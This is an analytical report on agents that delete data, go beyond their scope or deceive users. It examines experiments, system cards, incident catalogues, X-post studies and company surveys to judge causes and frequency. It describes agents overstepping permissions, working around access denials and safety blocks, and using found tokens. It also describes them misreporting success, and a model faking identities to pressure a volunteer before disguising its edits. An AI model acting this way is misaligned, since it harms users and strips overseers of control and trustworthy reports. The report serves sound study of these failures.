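More than one explanation can apply to the same event. Abdelwahab gives two for PocketOS. He writes that Railway's system carried out the agent's request as it would have any script's, which is an argument about permissions. He also writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", meaning how far the damage from an action spreads, and that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Amazon, by contrast, blamed the AWS outage on permissions alone.

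Single incidents rarely separate the three, because nobody can rerun them with one thing changed. Experiments can.

### Guessing at the target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether vague instructions lead agents to act on the wrong object. They wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code project or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool feature. They then wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether the action would affect a contained test system or a shared or production one. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording.

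The agents worked without confirmation steps. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right object, changed a wrong one, or done more than the task needed.

Naming the target made the largest difference. Agents that acted changed a wrong object in 9.6 per cent of runs when the instruction identified the target exactly, and in 75.1 per cent when the reference was as vague as "the old one". The share of runs in which they did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 to 8.6 per cent. The agents usually picked a plausible object from what they could see and went ahead.

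The size of the possible damage made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or production one. Refusals rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 per cent. This is the most direct support for Cyera's claim that agents don't weigh consequences as an engineer would. But the test compared only two levels of danger, both set by the wording of the instruction, and it used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, which were not the strongest models of mid-2026.

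The same experiment also shows that "nothing else" is too strong, because some agents do stop on their own, though more in response to missing information than to danger. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 stopped to ask the user a question in 44.5 per cent of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7 per cent. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, which a dangerous setting does not.

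An earlier experiment with agents that operate a whole desktop computer found similar guessing. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, wrote 90 tasks in which a sensible assistant would stop, ask or look more closely. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts. Agents often chose one by name without reading either, and the script deleted every file. Across nine models, agents showed an intention to pursue the goal regardless in an average of 80.8 per cent of tasks, and fully carried out that intention in 41.3 per cent.

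The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so those percentages do not show how often it happens in ordinary work. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, also date from 2025. The recurring faults are more useful here. In "execution-first bias", the agent works out how to do something without considering whether to do it, which is close to Cyera's description. In "request-primacy", the agent justifies a harmful step by pointing out that the user asked for it. That agent may well have seen the problem, so misjudgment does not explain its behaviour.

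### Knowing a rule and breaking it

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents mostly ignore rules. They used pairs of harmless requests that were identical except for a paragraph saying what the agent was allowed to touch. If agents mostly ignored rules, that paragraph would change little. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. An agent that deletes all five files completes the task but also destroys the passwords.

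The researchers ran 76 such pairs in Claude Code with three different models. Without the paragraph, the share of runs in which agents went out of scope rose from zero to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the overstepping in these pairs therefore happened because nobody had stated the limits. The effect was much smaller in a larger set of scenarios where the researchers also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the request, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

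The 3.9 per cent for Sonnet represents three runs in which the agent overstepped a stated limit. In each run, the agent may have knowingly broken the rule or misread it, and the count alone can't show which.

Better evidence of rule-breaking comes from tests that begin just after an agent has met a barrier, because the agent has already been warned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, includes two such tests. In the first, the agent has received a warning such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, looked for another way to do the task in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 per cent. In the second, another model has blocked a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get past the block in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra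 never did. However, the situations in the first test were mostly low-stakes, and an employee might also try to work around some of the barriers.

Anthropic goes further in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, reporting that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal and is aware at the time that they are transgressive. The evidence for this awareness comes from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity while it works. This is better evidence than a confession written afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's, though researchers still have to infer what the internal activity means. If they are right, Cyera's description of an agent that doesn't know which actions are off limits does not fit all of Mythos 5's behaviour.

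Stating a rule still helps with strong models. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly excluded it. Its notes show that it often considered the task's limits before going past them. An agent can think about a limit and still treat anything that isn't clearly banned as allowed.

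OpenAI gives much the same explanation for misbehaviour in coding. It blames a mix of overeagerness to finish and reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes an action is allowed unless it is unambiguously prohibited. Such an agent may understand the effect of its action and break no stated rule, so this is a fourth explanation, between misjudgment and disobedience. It would also resolve much of the contradiction in Cyera's account. The PocketOS agent had a rule against destructive git commands, but it deleted a disk, a similar action that the rule didn't cover.

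### Permissions and the program around the model

The AI Security Institute also ran a test with real internet access, described in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the intended limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one run, Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a real software project. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

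Two researchers explained the incident differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute pointed to human decisions. The institute had asked agents to hack, switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents internet access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Mitchell's account explains why the agents could reach real people, but not why some exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, or why one hid evidence of what it had done.

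Qu and colleagues measured how much the set-up matters. They ran the same models in four agent programs, each of which passes a model's commands to the computer and controls when the user is involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7 per cent of 500 scenarios in Claude Code but in only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The agents in OpenHands also completed more tasks, 74.8 per cent against 69.9 per cent in Claude Code, so the lower rate did not come from doing less. The OpenHands rates exclude runs that timed out, and a human reviewer who checked 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic findings of overstepping, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap.

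The choice of model also mattered. In Claude Code, Sonnet overstepped more than twice as often as MiniMax-M2.7, which did so in 11.8 per cent of scenarios. Both models had the same access, so permissions alone don't explain the difference.

Access also determines how far a mistake spreads. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents did more than the task needed in 16 per cent of runs on software releases, where most actions touch one object. They did so in 60 per cent of runs on live deployments and traffic, and in 77 per cent of runs on shared infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services.

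These experiments compare agents only with other agents, so they can't show whether a tired engineer would have made the same mistakes as often. They do support limiting what an agent can reach. A full test of the argument that "any person could have done it" would give engineers and agents the same vague instructions and the same token.

### Destructive actions by newer models

OpenAI's results suggest that training can give agents some limits, whereas Cyera's argument implies that agents will always lack them. In one set of tests, agents worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, though every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a written instruction on when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

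| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Sol stopped taking destructive actions once it had the policy, so a clear instruction was enough to prevent them in these tests. Astra took none even without the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent has only a goal.

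OpenAI ran a second test on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Each model produced the next step in a task while another program simulated the tools. A monitoring model graded the results and flagged severe misbehaviour, which includes deleting cloud data without approval, in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked why notifications arrived twice, and Astra found a running service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although its total was lower. Finding and using a token in this way also made the PocketOS deletion possible.

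Models may behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's notes showed such a suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model mentioned such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. Suspicion is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

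### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, collects cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It began doing so for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

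METR (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. Deception includes lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that lower the risk of getting caught. The catalogue therefore excludes honest misjudgments, so it gives examples of the second explanation but can't show how common that explanation is compared with the others.

Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent, and most of these probably happened in real use. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It grades overreach and deception in four tiers each, by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier.

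Deception appears in 25 of the 44 cases, but this doesn't mean that agents deceive people in 57 per cent of incidents, because the cases are a selection. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and included only the ones it found most interesting after a quick review. Deception makes a case more interesting, and so more likely to be included. The public cases depend on what companies choose to publish, and 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, with the other three from an OpenAI blog post. The catalogue also doesn't count the tasks that agents completed without trouble, which are needed to calculate any rate.

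Cyera's count seems to have grown little, if at all, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, from August 2026, still gives 44. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. That would help tell the explanations apart, because an investigator could rerun the same model in the same situation and change only the wording of the rule or the token's permissions.

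### Whether the damage will become harder to see

Halamish and Tokarev call deletions and runaway bills crude failures, and think basic controls would stop most of them. As agents become more capable and independent, they expect failures to shift towards hidden corruption, which is harder to block. They don't say when this will happen or how to measure it. They also predict that data exposure will grow fastest. Both forecasts could come true, but a company can't tell from them which problem to prepare for first.

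The first half of the forecast has reasonable support. In OpenAI's office tests, either a written policy or a newer model alone reduced destructive actions to 0.0 per cent. But deletions may continue for years at companies that use older models or turn the controls off.

For the second half, the most relevant experiment is *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It started with ordinary coding tasks that already had a test for success. A language model then made a small, innocent-looking change to each request and wrote a second test to detect a particular kind of harm. The agent saw neither test. In one task, the user wanted a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same lines twice. An agent solved this by emptying the source file. The destination file was correct, so a user who checked only that file would have accepted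 the work.

Four strong models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95.1 per cent of 150 such tasks, but 37.0 per cent without the harm. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that nothing else went wrong, and Cyera's forecast depends on this point. The 58.2 per cent of tasks that ended in both success and harm is not a rate for normal use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier model had already done the harm. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of a sample of 25 tasks as invalid.

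The emptied file could count as a deletion or as hidden corruption, so a shift from one to the other could partly reflect how people classify such cases.

The tests also don't show hidden failures growing from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 did hidden harm in 72.0 per cent of the tasks set by Chen and colleagues, and Opus 5 in 56.2 per cent. In OpenAI's coding tests, Sol misreported its own work four times as often as Astra. Across the simulated Codex tasks, flags for milder misbehaviour, such as claiming more success than the agent had achieved, fell by 30 per cent between the two models, while severe flags fell by 53 per cent, so the milder ones now make up a larger share. These grades measure severity rather than visibility, so they support only a modest version of the forecast, in which there are fewer failures per task but a larger share of them are subtle.

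Data exposure may be more likely to grow in relative terms. With the confirmation policy in place, Astra took no destructive actions in the office tests but still leaked data in 4.5 per cent of them.

The claim that subtle failures are harder to stop has firmer support. OpenAI finds that a monitor watching only an agent's actions could flag many highly destructive ones, but that subtle misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake. The model's notes can help distinguish the two, but Astra's notes reveal its misbehaviour less often than those of earlier models.

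Companies could test the forecast by checking a random sample of their agents' finished work every few months, using the same checks each time and comparing the data with a copy from before the task. The forecast would be wrong if corruption fell as fast as deletions did, or if deletions stayed common at companies that require approval for them. Public incident reports would be a poor test, because a rise in reports of hidden corruption could just mean that companies had started looking for it.

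## Judging whether the harm is rising

Halamish and Tokarev forecast which kinds of damage will grow, and say the total has already risen sharply. They found 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a jump that began in December. In their shorter text, they attribute the jump to companies starting to let agents act unattended, and say the number of incidents "followed the new permissions rather than any new model release". In the longer text, they also cite wider use of agents.

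A company would respond differently to each cause. If agents do more damage because they have wider permissions, it can remove some of those permissions. If companies are simply using more agents, the total will rise even though each agent is no more dangerous.

### How large the jump could be

The text gives no monthly figures from December onwards. It also leaves open whether the 27 cases belong to the 188 or the 344.

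Before December 2025, there were about 2.5 cases a month on average (27 over 11 months). If those 27 are part of the 188, at most 161 cases remain for the six months from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 27 a month, which is up to 11 times the earlier average. If they are part of the 344, at most 317 remain, or about 53 a month, which is up to 22 times the earlier average.

These are only ceilings, because the collection starts in September 2023 and Halamish and Tokarev give no number for the 16 months before January 2025. Any cases from those months must be subtracted from the 161 or the 317. If those months also averaged 2.5 cases, the later averages would fall to about 20 and 46 a month. The ceilings are also based on six full months. The report came out on 28 May, and if the researchers stopped collecting at the start of that month, the ceilings would be 32 and 63 a month.

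The shape of the rise is also unclear. The longer text describes a "sharp step-function increase", meaning the number of incidents jumped to a new level. According to the shorter text, the curve follows the agents' autonomy, which "is still climbing", so the number should keep growing. A company planning for next year would expect about the same number of incidents in the first case and many more in the second.

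### Whether the release dates fit

Halamish and Tokarev link the jump to four tools: Claude Code, Cursor's agent mode, Devin and OpenClaw. Three were already available before December 2025. Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent, in March 2024 and made it generally available that December. Cursor added its agent mode in late 2024. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and the full version in May. Only OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, appeared close to the jump. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) dates it to November 2025.

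Cyera's explanation could still be right, because it depends on when companies started using the tools rather than when the tools were released. Large companies often take months to approve new software. But they don't all approve it in the same month, so their adoption would more naturally produce a gradual rise than a sudden jump.

The dates also don't distinguish the effect of permissions from the effect of models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several new models from the same weeks, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November and GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, in December. More followed in February. A jump in December fits those releases at least as well as the four tools. To rule out the models, Halamish and Tokarev would need a comparison, such as a group of companies that changed models but kept the same permissions, and they offer none.

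### Other reasons for a jump

The number of known cases can also rise because more agents are in use, or because people find and report more of the damage. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Agents act unattended more often | More damage per task, mostly in tasks where nobody approved the steps |
| Companies use more agents | More damage in total, but about the same amount per task |
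| More people post about failures | A steep rise in minor failures, and a smaller one in outages that customers would notice anyway |
| Researchers search new sources | A jump where a new source begins, and none in the sources they searched throughout |
| Recent events are easier to find | Many missed cases when somebody searches specifically for early 2025 |

Testing the first two rows requires a count of the tasks agents carried out, which public incident records don't contain. Halamish and Tokarev could test the other three with the data they already have, if they recorded a source and date for each case.

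New sources deserve particular attention because the AI Incident Database, one of the two sources Cyera names, shows no comparable jump. Atherton, who writes the database's quarterly summaries, reports that it added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 from November to January (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It added 109 from February to April 2026. These totals are weak evidence against a rise in damage by agents, because most entries concern other matters, such as deepfake scams, and the number of additions depends partly on how much the editors can process.

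The breakdown by type is more useful. In his summary for February to April, Atherton noticed an "uptick" in failures of agents and similar software, but that group contains only seven incidents. Three are the losses at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and AWS. Others affected individuals, including one whose agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Cyera's ceilings imply about 80 or 160 company cases in three months. If the real figures are anywhere near that, most of the cases came from elsewhere, probably GitHub complaints and forum threads. The trend then depends on whether Cyera searched those places as thoroughly for early 2025 as for early 2026.

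A determined search for older cases can turn up many. While following media coverage of an election in Kosovo in 2026, Atherton worked backwards through the local press and added a cluster of earlier incidents. A similar search for coding-agent incidents from early 2025 might find many more than 27 cases.

Delays in reporting, by contrast, could make the rise look less steep in Cyera's graph than it really is, because a count that ends in May 2026 misses some of the latest events. The AWS outage happened in December 2025 but became public in February. Also in February, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, but the case entered the database only between May and July. Halamish and Tokarev don't say whether they date a case by the event or by the first report of it, which could move cases by months.

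### Counting what people post on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience addressed one of these explanations by comparing the growth in incidents with the growth in posts about them. Their study, which the UK's AI Security Institute funded, covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, including the month in which Cyera sees the break.

They study scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from what its users or developers want. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which must either be covert or pursue such goals, but need not do both. Examples include an agent openly ignoring an instruction or lying about having finished a job.

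The researchers worked in four stages.

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with the subject. Its instructions were to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 posts remained. The researchers call these "transcripts", though some of the images may show something else.
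3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It had to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript.
4. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5, merged those about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. It also means the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor or the source is doubtful in some way. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer turned the code down, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

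The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that combined AI with any negative reaction grew only 1.3-fold, and posts that passed the second stage grew 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. The number of credible incidents per post that passed the second stage therefore nearly tripled. That ratio should have stayed roughly the same if people had only become keener to post about misbehaving AI.

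That is good evidence against the simplest version of the reporting explanation, but it doesn't rule out that people learned to attach better evidence. A developer who complained in words in October might have posted a screenshot of the agent's log in February, and only the second post could score above 0. A famous case can also lead other people to report their own. The story of Summer Yue's emails accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers merged these into one incident but couldn't remove any separate complaints that the story prompted.

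Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise could come from more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report, or a greater tendency among agents to misbehave. They have no count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so they can't calculate a rate.

Their figures don't support a sudden jump in December either. Subtracting the first and last periods from the total leaves 314 incidents for the 88 days in between, from 13 November to 8 February. The daily average was 2.0 in the first period, 3.6 in the middle one and 10.0 in the last. If the number had jumped to its final level on 1 December and stayed there, the middle period would have contained about 700 incidents. Most of the growth came later, in a period when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models and the OpenClaw story spread. This study is therefore evidence for a rise but not for Cyera's date,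 although Cyera counts different events and its own count could still have jumped in December.

### Errors and criticism

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked their method more openly than Cyera did. Two experts independently scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' combined scores was 0.77. But the 52 posts were chosen to mix clear examples with irrelevant ones, whereas only about one post in 200 in the real collection scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave such a score to 0.1 per cent of the rest, about 180 of the 895 posts counted would be false positives. If the error rate stayed the same, these errors would inflate the total but not the trend, because they would grow only as fast as the number of posts collected.

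The researchers also made some mistakes when merging posts about the same event. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, and the researchers split them into five incidents. Two of the posts describe the same database deletion, two describe a wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several agents' failures. The database deletion is Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the study period begins, yet it seems to be counted once in October and again in December. A few mistakes like this can't produce a fivefold rise, but they show that the date of a post is an unreliable guide to when the event happened.

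In an opinion piece for the Indian technology site Sify, the journalist Bordoloi objects to the word "scheming" because it implies intent, when an agent that deletes files may have misunderstood its instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and that limited ability may better explain the most serious harms they found. The objection matters less to a company that has lost a database, because it needs to recover the data whatever the agent intended.

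Bordoloi's statistical argument is weaker. He divides the 698 incidents by roughly 180,000 posts, gets 0.39 per cent, and concludes that AI systems show no scheming 99.61 per cent of the time. But the 0.39 per cent is the share of posts that passed a screening, like Cyera's 344 out of 7,246 records, not a failure rate. Bordoloi is right that a random sample of chats would estimate frequency better, though the 100 users he proposes would be too few to detect rare events.

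Researchers have also criticised work on scheming more generally. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes José Orallo of Cambridge University, who thinks that "AI evaluation is in disarray". That criticism concerns artificial tests, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues used public posts partly to avoid the problems with such tests.

### Why scheming is not the same as company harm

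Even a perfect count of scheming-related incidents would not measure the harm that Cyera counts. Many of the 698 incidents caused no loss. In one, an agent built on the Chinese model Kimi pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. The 698 also include incidents involving private users, which would fail the test of whether a company suffered the harm.

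The study also leaves out much of what Cyera wants to count. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to treat a doubtful case as an ordinary error and score it below 5. An agent that misreads an error message and runs up a large bill has harmed the company without scheming, so a strict scorer should reject the case. Both counts include cases such as AWS and DataTalks.Club, but either count could rise while the other fell.

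Cyera's count and this study may not be independent either. Halamish and Tokarev took their example of hidden corruption from an unnamed report about "scheming" in real use, which may well be this study. If Cyera added incidents from the study, some of the rise in its count would come from a source that begins in October 2025, and the study could not separately confirm the rise.

### After May 2026

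The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, which still relies on posts on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) repeats the July figure and adds no separate count.

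July's count was about the same as that of the earlier study, which found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. June's count, a little over 150, was about half that. Unless the observatory changed its method, the count fell considerably after March and then recovered. Companies are unlikely to have halved their use of agents in the spring and doubled it again in the summer, so much of the change probably comes from what people chose to post. The doubling from June to July is therefore poor evidence of a trend, although the level in both March and July was far above that of October 2025.

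One of the observatory's recent incidents harmed a person, but no company lost data or money. An OpenClaw agent working for a gym member in Australia removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place.

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, about a third more than in the previous three months, but the part closest to Cyera's subject did not grow. Atherton puts agents and cybersecurity in one group of 11 incidents for this period, compared with 12 across two separate groups for February to April. At least six of the 11 involve an attacker, such as a criminal using AI to break into a company's cloud account. The group also includes three events without an obvious attacker, including the case of Summer Yue's emails, but all three happened before May. Atherton warns that the groups do not measure how often harm occurs,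 and several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff.

The OECD's monitor, which covers AI incidents of every kind, had listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards by the end of October. According to a note on the monitor's page, they have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall while the number of incidents rises, if other AI news grows faster, and it doesn't measure agent incidents separately.

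News coverage of agents in the autumn mostly concerned actions against outsiders, which would not add to a count of companies harmed by their own agents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October, includes the false identities that Mythos 5 created during the AI Security Institute's test. It also includes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website while Anthropic had it practising tasks on random web pages, and failed attempts by agents to hack a Canadian government site.

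## Estimating how common the harm is

A company cannot tell how likely it is to suffer this kind of harm from a count alone, even an exact one whose rise is fully explained. It needs a rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by the number of chances for one to happen. That denominator could be the number of companies that use agents, sessions their agents run, or single actions those agents take. Halamish and Tokarev give none of these. Their figures of 7,246 and 344 are both counts of things people reported, and sessions in which nothing went wrong produced no reports to collect.

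Suppose that 188 companies each suffer one such harm in a year. If 1,000 companies use agents, nearly one in five is harmed. If a million do, about one in 5,300 is. The rate per action can be far lower. If 1,000 companies use agents and each company's agents take a million actions a year, about one action in 5.3 million does the harm. The same 188 events are then common per company but very rare per action, so a firm selling safeguards and a firm selling agents could each quote a correct figure that suits its case.

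The two numbers in the division also have to cover the same period and the same kind of event. SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a commentary by the head of a security company, puts the number of agents active in companies in 2025 at 28.6 million. Dividing that by 188 gives one harm for every 152,000 agents, but the result means little because the 188 cases come from 33 months and include only harms that became public. The commentary also gives no source for its figure and doesn't specify whether a program that starts a new agent for every task counts as one agent or thousands.

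### What agents do in ordinary use

AI developers can observe ordinary use because agents built on their models send them a request for each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Anthropic's model Claude label each call from its context. They checked the labels against internal data where they could. By these labels, 0.8 per cent of the actions were irreversible, 73 per cent had a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a confirmation step.

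The 0.8 per cent of calls labelled irreversible, about 8,000 in the sample, does not measure harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the company usually wanted the agent to send. A disastrous deletion can also look reversible, because undoing it depends on backups that the labelling model may have no information about.

Counting by action also makes the figure look small. If an agent edited files 124 times and then emailed a customer in each session, 0.8 per cent of its actions would be irreversible, but every session would include an irreversible action. Anthropic warns that its sample gives too much weight to work with many steps, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

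The figures for oversight are probably too high. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was moderating somebody's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Claude may also have missed some oversight, because customers can review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic does not see. The researchers also could not distinguish live systems from tests, and they suspect that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests.

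People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67 per cent on the most complex. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops) against 5 per cent for new users, so they were still watching. Even so, the 73 per cent may not apply to a company whose developers use agents all day.

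The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted more than roughly 40 minutes. In one of Cyera's cases, issue 41708, a user who lost much of a Windows drive had been away for about 40 minutes. If the agent worked throughout, this was an exceptionally long run. Anthropic did not publish how many long runs there were or how many ended badly, so a researcher cannot tell from its data whether long runs are more dangerous.

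### What companies tell surveyors

A survey of companies has a built-in denominator, the number of people who answered. Its weakness is that respondents decide for themselves which events to count.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 65 per cent reported at least one incident related to an AI agent in the past year. That is about 272 organisations, more than the 188 cases that Halamish and Tokarev found in public records over 33 months. Many incidents never become public, which explains part of the difference. But "incident" probably also includes events much smaller than a deleted database.

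Infosecurity Magazine lists the consequences that respondents reported: data exposure (61 per cent), disrupted operations (43), unintended actions in business processes (41), financial losses (35) and delays to services (31). "Data exposure" could mean customer records on the open internet, or a salary file that one unauthorised colleague could read. An incident "related to" an agent could also involve an attacker, which would exclude it from Cyera's count. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all 418 respondents or only to those with an incident. If they refer only to those with an incident, financial losses affected about 23 per cent of the whole sample instead of 35.

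According to the Cloud Security Alliance, every incident that respondents reported had a material effect on the business. That is hard to believe, because the category is so broad. People may have remembered only the incidents that mattered, or the survey's wording may have led them to name an effect.

The same organisation got a lower figure from a survey it ran in September and November 2025. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47 per cent of 445 respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Two random samples of this size would rarely differ by 18 points, as these surveys do, by chance alone. Growing use of agents may explain some of the gap, but differences in the questions and in who volunteered could explain it just as well.

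Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked more useful questions. It surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 65 per cent said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. The match with the Cloud Security Alliance's 65 per cent is a coincidence, since going out of scope and having an incident are different events. According to TechInformed, 29 per cent of all EMA's respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and 36 per cent reported a near miss that somebody caught in time. More than half of those whose agents went out of scope therefore reported no material harm.

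The 29 per cent, about 59 organisations, is the best of these figures for a large company that wants to know how often agents cause trouble. It is little help in judging how bad the trouble was. EMA's examples of impact include data exposure and financial or reputational damage, and its report does not separate them by type or severity, so an organisation that wasted a little money could have given the same answer as one that lost a database. The sample excludes small companies such as PocketOS and, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, includes organisations that were only evaluating agents, which had less opportunity for harm.

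Respondents can miss incidents as well as exaggerate them. In EMA's survey, 47 per cent had no reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46 per cent could not easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that seven organisations usually learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner.

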